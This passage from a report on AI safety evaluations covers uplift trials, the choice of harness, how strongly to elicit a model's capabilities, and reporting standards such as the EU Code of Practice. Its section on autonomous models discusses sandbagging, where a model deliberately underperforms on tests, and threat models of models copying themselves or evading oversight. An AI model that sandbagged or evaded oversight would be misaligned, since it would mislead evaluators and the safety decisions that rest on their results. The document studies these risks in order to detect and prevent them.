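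METR used the compute data to help rule out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had increased its training compute faster than before. METR had to rely on judgement to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and its guess was about 80%. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Much of the acceleration therefore probably came from researchers working with agents, a combination that no autonomous benchmark measures.

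Kwa's estimate for individual researchers is roughly consistent with this. Research also depends on computing power, and under a formula that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the speed-up from AI alone is also 1.8 times. Both figures are so uncertain that the agreement may be luck.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams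 Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot test that finding without the redacted details. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled everything.

The assessment already bears on a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

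### What the records lack without a comparison group

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed to the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This design controls for lasting differences between people, but not for other changes that happened when the tools arrived.

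Suppose an engineer completes 10 changes in June and 20 in July, after starting to use a new agent. If colleagues without the agent also went from 10 to 20 because a product launch was near, the agent may have added nothing. If they stayed at 10, it may have doubled the engineer's output. The engineer's own record is the same in both cases. At a company where nearly everybody uses agents, there may be no colleagues without one to compare with.

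Records of use also leave out the tasks that people choose to do themselves. A high success rate in transcripts may mean that an agent is very capable, or that its users know which tasks not to give it.

The records also can't show whether one interaction mode works better than another. Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better model could have caused both changes. With any given model, intervening less often might make the results worse. Finding out would require varying how often people intervene while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

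## Which setting a safety evaluation or an uplift trial should use

Evaluators who run their own test can control conditions that usage records don't specify, such as which tools people have, how much of the work they give the model, and whom they are compared with. These choices can change the result several-fold. Suppose 10% of novices complete a difficult technical task with only the internet, 15% complete it when they can also chat with a model, and 45% complete it when they use the same model as an agent that runs programs and checks its own work. The measured uplift would be 5 percentage points in a trial of chat and 35 in a trial of the agent.

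Another trial might let participants choose. If a fifth of them use the agent, the rest use chat, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the success rate is

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 45% = 21%

and the trial reports 11 points. Suppose also that the agent completes the task 70% of the time by itself, in a harness that the evaluator built. None of these figures is a mistake, but they answer different questions.

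| Setting | Success rate | Gain over internet only | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15% | 5 points | What does a chat-only product add? |
| Free choice, a fifth use the agent | 21% | 11 points | What does access add, given people's current habits? |
| Agent for everyone | 45% | 35 points | What would access add if everyone used the agent? |
| Agent alone, in the evaluator's harness | 70% | Not an uplift | What can the model do without a person? |

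A company that relied on the chat trial when deciding whether to release the agent would underestimate the uplift by a factor of seven.

The free-choice figure depends on habits, which can change quickly. If four fifths of people are using the agent a year later, the success rate rises to 39% and the uplift to 29 points, even though the model and the agent haven't changed. A trial that takes a year to plan, run and publish may therefore reflect how people worked a year earlier.

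The agent's effect is also hard to measure in a free-choice trial. People who choose an agent may be more skilled to begin with, so comparing them with the chat users would be unfair. Researchers can avoid this by randomising who is offered the agent. If a group with chat alone succeeds 15% of the time and a group with a choice of both succeeds 21% of the time, offering the agent added 6 points. If only a fifth of the group took up the offer, and it made no difference to the rest, those who used the agent gained 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 points over what they would have achieved with chat. Dividing the original 11 points by a fifth would give 55, which is far too high because the chat users gained something too.

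*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect of offering people the AI tool as the main result, and the effect among those who used it as a check. That order suits a company deciding whether to buy an AI product for its staff. For misuse, the effect among users matters more, because a determined attacker will use the better tool.

Autonomous scores can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating uplift. Someone who estimated novice uplift from the 70% autonomous score would get 60 points, when novices gain only 35 with the agent and 5 with chat. This could realistically happen, because models often outscored the novices using them in the biology tests. However, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that testing an AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse. They are right when the person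 supplies something the model lacks. If the task includes handling a physical sample, the agent scores zero on its own, but a person using it may finish. An autonomous score is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on what people can do with a model.

### Five claims and the tests they need

The right setting depends on the claim the result is meant to support. The table lists a suitable test for each of five common claims.

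| Claim | Mode | Harness and budget | People and training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice can get dangerous help | Chat and agents, in separate groups | Products a novice can buy or download, used for weeks | Novices, some with training in AI use and some without | Novices with the internet and no AI |
| A skilled attacker can do more | Experts directing agents, plus autonomous runs | Custom tools, further training of the model, and the attacker's full budget | Experts with months of practice | Experts with the tools and free models they already have |
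| A model can cause harm without human direction | Autonomous run | The best harness available, with at least the access the model will have in use, and tokens until the score levels off | None | A threshold set in advance, often from human performance |
| AI speeds up AI research | Researchers with agents, plus autonomous runs | The company's internal tools and computing power | The company's own researchers, after practice | Similar researchers with an older model or no AI |
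| Models are improving at a certain rate | Autonomous run | One harness at several budgets, and a second harness as a check | None | Earlier models under the same conditions |

#### A novice seeking help

A threat model has to describe the novice in some detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. That budget would cover about 1,500 agent runs at roughly $10 each, which is what AISI paid for an average long run on its cyber tasks. Novices can also install a ready-made agent without knowing how to build one, so a trial of novices should not default to chat.

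A null result is informative only if the trial could have detected an uplift large enough to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. In the invented example, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have that chance of detecting the 5-point gain from chat, but only about 36 in each group to detect the 35-point gain from the agent, which is the setting that matters more for safety.

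For a claim that uplift is negligible, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide how much uplift would matter and then check whether the confidence interval around their estimate lies entirely within that limit. If a chat trial with 77 people in each group found success rates of 10% in the control group and 15% in the chat group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 14 percentage points. This would support a claim that chat adds less than 15 points, but not that it adds less than 10. Similarly, the main result of Active Site's laboratory trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

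Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold rise as an example of an effect worth planning for. However, a threshold based on a ratio can miss large effects. The agent in the example raises success 4.5-fold, just short of that threshold, even though nearly half the novices succeed with its help. A fivefold rise is also impossible if more than 20% of people succeed without AI.

The choice of task also limits what a null result can show. Nobody can ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so trials use safe substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a substitute should first predict performance on related tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25. That is a low bar, because it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, so a null result on such a substitute would be weak evidence about the dangerous task.

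#### A skilled attacker with custom tools

The security rules in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) describe a serious attacker equivalent to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. Giving a model ten attempts at each task does not simulate such a group.

If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, ten attempts have a 1% chance of producing at least one success. With 5,000 attempts, the chance rises above 99%, at a total cost of $50,000 if each attempt costs $10. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Evaluators who report a null result in this setting therefore have to state the number of attempts, and the result covers only the tools and training they tried.

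The comparison group is harder to choose. Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift relative to the conventional tools people already have, and skilled attackers can already download AI models for free. If attackers succeed 10% of the time without AI, 35% with a free model and 45% with a new one, the new model adds 35 points compared with no AI but 10 compared with the free model.

Using only the newest existing model as the baseline can hide a large total change. Suppose success starts at 10% and three releases raise it to 20%, 31% and 45%. A company with a 15-point limit per release would approve all three, although together they add 35 points. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline includes AI assistance. An evaluator should report both the gain over existing models, which measures the effect of one release, and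 the gain over no AI, which measures how much the overall risk has changed.

#### A model acting without human direction

If the concern is that a model could copy itself or evade oversight, there is no user whose mistakes might limit it, so the test should be an autonomous run with at least the permissions and tools the model will have in use. A weak harness is a particularly bad choice here because a capable model with command-line access might write itself a better one.

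Evaluators who report a null result need evidence that the model performed as well as it could. Some models may deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and the European Commission's Code requires developers to minimise this risk. One check is to train the model further on similar tasks, because a sandbagging model's score may rise suddenly. If the score stays low after this training, with a large budget and in several harnesses, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that the model currently lacks the capability. A high score shows that the model can do the task, but not that it would do so unprompted. The Code treats such tendencies separately from capabilities.

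#### AI speeding up AI research

Companies' thresholds mix two claims about AI research, that AI can automate it and that AI can speed it up. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, Anthropic and OpenAI both treat the ability to automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk, and an autonomous run can test for that ability. But AI could speed up a company's research long before it replaces anybody, and measuring the speedup requires researchers working with their usual agents.

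A trial that compares a new model with an older one, as METR's pilot did, avoids asking researchers to give up AI. If the two groups make equal progress and the confidence interval is narrow, the new model adds little beyond the older one on that task over that period, though AI as a whole might still add a lot. The trial would also miss any gains from running hundreds of agents at once unless researchers had the computing power to do so.

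#### A trend across model generations

For tracking a trend, using the same harness throughout matters more than using a realistic one, but a single harness can hide progress. Suppose an old model scores 50% in a simple harness and 60% in a fuller one, while a new model scores 52% and 70%. The gain is 2 points in the simple harness and 10 in the fuller one. A null result in the simple harness would mean only that the new model is no better under that harness's restrictions.

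Zhang and colleagues therefore require at least two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment and stopping rules. Evaluators of long tasks should also test several token budgets, because a small budget flattens the trend.

### How strong the elicitation should be, and who should do it

METR and the UK AI Security Institute are among the main advocates of strong elicitation for dangerous capabilities. The main objection is that it has no clear end point, because evaluators can always try another prompt, another tool or another month of training. The European Commission's Code does not set one. It defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", and the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so the standard changes as research advances.

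Evaluators can reply that they only need to do better than the relevant attacker could, with some margin, rather than reach the maximum. Suppose the threshold for concern is 60%. Evaluators have a reasonable case for stopping if three more weeks of work raise a model's score from 30% to 31%, but not if the same work raises it from 45% to 55%. Slow progress does not prove that the limit is near, however, because fixing one fault in a harness can make a score jump. The reply is also weaker for models that anyone can download, because outsiders can keep improving them for years and the developer cannot withdraw them.

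Vaccaro and colleagues put more weight on realistic use. In their human-AI condition, participants use the interface and interaction patterns that people would have after release. The results therefore reflect how users leave out facts and ignore good advice, which an autonomous score doesn't measure.

Realistic tests go out of date, as the rise from 11 to 29 points showed. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers to vary the conditions most likely to increase uplift, including users' training, the harness, the computing power per answer and the chance to practise. A trial could then report results both for typical current use and for the way enthusiasts use AI, which may indicate how ordinary users will use it next year.

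They also propose to forecast the uplift of new models from benchmark scores:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the predicted uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier trials. Researchers would then need human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crossed a limit. This could save a lot of time, but few trials exist, and each supplies roughly one data point per model tested. Weights estimated from chat trials would also give wrong predictions when people moved to agents. In the invented example, uplift goes from 5 to 35 points while the model and its benchmark scores stay the same. The formula would need a term for the interaction mode, and researchers would need enough trials in each mode to estimate it.

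Groups that compare models tend to prefer one fixed harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses standard harnesses, and Epoch AI has recommended mini-SWE-agent for comparisons. Zhang and colleagues accept this method as valid but object that any standard harness suits some models better than others, and that fixing it rules out gains from a better harness. Supporters of a fixed harness can reply that a ranking under stated conditions is still useful if readers don't take it to show the models' best performance.

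How often rankings depend on the harness is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses and checked whether each pair of models changed places between each pair of harnesses. This happened in six of nine comparisons, the most possible in such a grid, but random rankings would produce an average of 4.5. The researchers had picked models with similar scores, and the gaps between them within a harness were at most 5 points on 100 tasks, so chance could explain much of the reordering.

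Another objection is that customers use a model and harness together, so separating them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection when a company is choosing a product, but argue that separating them is still necessary when someone uses the score to rank models.

Kulveit and colleagues want evaluations to focus on people and AI working together, mainly because of how tests influence development rather than how well they measure capability. They argue that tests which pit AI against humans steer developers towards replacing people, and that developers neglect skills such as asking good questions and expressing uncertainty. They cite research in which raising an AI's standalone accuracy made the human-AI team less useful, because people found the system harder to predict.

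People can work with a model in very different ways, which complicates the proposal. In a creative writing study by Chen and Chan, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model gave feedback on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, apparently because they stuck too closely to it. A trial that reports only that participants "had AI" would not capture this difference.

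To address the usual objection that testing with people costs too much, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation: autonomous benchmarks for quick screening, simulated users for product development, and real participants for critical decisions before release. The tiers are sensible, but the middle one is the weakest because simulated users have matched real ones poorly. Kulveit and colleagues themselves would use simulation only for screening and early development.

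When there is time for only one test before a release, strong elicitation is the best choice. If a model fails at the intellectual part of a task even with expert help and a large budget, a novice with a chat window is unlikely to get that part from it. A novice's failure with the model, however, doesn't show that an expert would also fail. A high score under strong elicitation is harder to interpret, because ordinary users may not be able to reproduce it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates this asymmetry with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on which untrained people score 60%. A model score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous capability, while a score above 60% would be only weak evidence for one and would require further testing. A trial with people should follow, with precautions in place until the results are available.

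### What current standards require

#### Reporting benchmarks

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its developers refined the criteria with comments from 23 experts. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For full marks on elicitation, it must give the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the prompts, tools and harness, and the limits on time and tokens. It must also explain the threat model and state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators chose those scores in advance.

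Evaluators should ideally test the model both with and without its safeguards. The version without them usually stands in for an attacker who has found a way around them, but it is not always the stronger version. In one OpenAI report, the model with safeguards scored higher on two biology or chemistry tests, possibly because the training that removed refusals had also damaged its abilities.

STREAM also requires results under alternative conditions, or a statement that nobody tested any. In its sample table, an imaginary model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with the better harness, a larger budget and the best of five answers. The last step changes both the budget and the number of answers, so a reader cannot tell which produced the 11-point gain.

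The standard covers benchmarks, and its creators say it is not sufficient for uplift studies. It grades only the reporting, so a clear account of a badly flawed test can earn full marks. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, a developer can give it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the information.

#### Reporting randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines* gives 33 guidelines for trials with people. It requires researchers to measure participants' experience with AI before assigning them to groups, keep the model version fixed, record how much each person uses the AI, and watch for AI use in the control group. It also provides a template for stating results. For the invented free-choice trial, the template would give something like "Among novices attempting this task, the offer of chat and an agent raised completion by 11 points over eight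 weeks, compared with internet access alone." Readers would also need to know that only a fifth of those offered the agent used it.

Two of the guidelines are hard to apply to trials of agents. One requires the groups to have identical interfaces apart from the AI. This works for chat, where the control group can use the same screen without the model. But an agent is useful largely because it can access files and programs, so a control group with the same screen and no agent loses that ability as well as the agent's answers. The other guideline discourages giving extra training only to the AI group, because the training itself might help. Active Site avoided this problem by giving both groups the same course. A trial designed to measure the value of training could randomise it separately.

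The guidelines also conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues on statistical thresholds. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims because false positives could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and want lenient corrections for multiple tests because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. With 77 people in each group and true success rates of 10% and 21%, a trial would detect the difference about half the time at 0.05 and less than a fifth of the time at 0.005. The lenient threshold makes more sense for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, and the strict one for announcing that a product makes people more productive. Both sources require interval estimates, which let readers apply their own standard.

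*Principles and Guidelines* states that nobody has yet tested whether following its advice improves research, and that agents may change how people work with AI in ways it does not account for.

#### Disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a Harness Card. It has seven headings: where the agent runs and its limits, its tools, how the harness manages context, when it retries, what it logs, how it checks results, and what the agent is permitted to do. The interaction mode appears only under permissions, as a list of points where a human must approve an action. A study in which people steer the agent throughout would therefore need a more detailed card.

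They also propose three measurements from the record of each run: how often the agent recovers from an error within a set number of steps, how much of the relevant information stays in its context, and how long a correction takes to reach the model. These could help explain why one harness beats another, but the researchers did not collect them in their experiment.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in disclosure. A developer could try twenty harnesses, publish only the best score and still fill in the card correctly. Readers would need to know how many harnesses the developer tried and whether it put the same effort into the comparison models.

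#### The European Union's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is the only one of these documents with a direct link to law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who do not sign must show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The safety chapter applies only to models in the Commission's systemic-risk category, which includes a small number of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

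Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's text requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to "at least" match both the likely misusers' abilities and the expected context of use. These rules conflict less than they first appear to, because each matching rule sets only a minimum. A developer may test a model in a harness that no novice could build, but not in one weaker than its customers will have. The expected context includes products that the developer is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models that it cannot rule out for its own. A developer that expects to sell an agent therefore cannot rely on chat tests alone.

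The Code also requires external validity, which means that results should be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Developers can show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. In that documentation, a developer would have to explain how a 70% autonomous score relates to what a novice could achieve, but the Code does not prescribe a method for doing so.

It requires enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering time to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is more than SecureBio had for GPT-5.5 but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so such a trial would have to use an earlier model.

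Several provisions address results going out of date. Under the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, which can include changes in computing power per answer or in what the model has access to. A major new harness could be such a trigger. Developers should also consider how fast people are adopting the technology. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code itself regularly, for example every two years. At the doubling time METR reported in November, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

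Under the European Commission's Code, a developer can skip independent external evaluation if its model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. Part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. If those benchmarks use a small token budget, a new model could match the old one on them and still be far more capable on long runs. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the developer know of no important differences in capability and allow a margin for measurement error. Requiring the comparison at more than one token budget would be safer.

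Developers' published practice has been uneven. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared public reports from eight developers with Appendix 3.2. It found that some cyber tests used flexible token limits and some tests of weapons-related knowledge reported results from five attempts. Flexible limits help a developer learn what a model can do, but readers need the actual numbers to interpret the score.

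### What a report must state

None of these standards covers every setting. For a reader to interpret a capability or uplift score, the report has to state:

1. the claim it supports, including who is acting, with what skills, money and time, and what result would count against the claim
2. the exact model version and the safeguards in place
3. the harness, including its tools, context management and stopping rule, and how many others the evaluators tried
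4. the interaction mode, including who approves actions and how many participants used each tool
5. the limits on tokens, time and attempts, and whether the score was still rising when runs reached them
6. the participants' expertise and training, and which AI tools the comparison group could use
7. the number of tasks, runs and people, the interval around the result, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect
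8. the known differences from real use, and what change in the model, tools or habits would call for a new test
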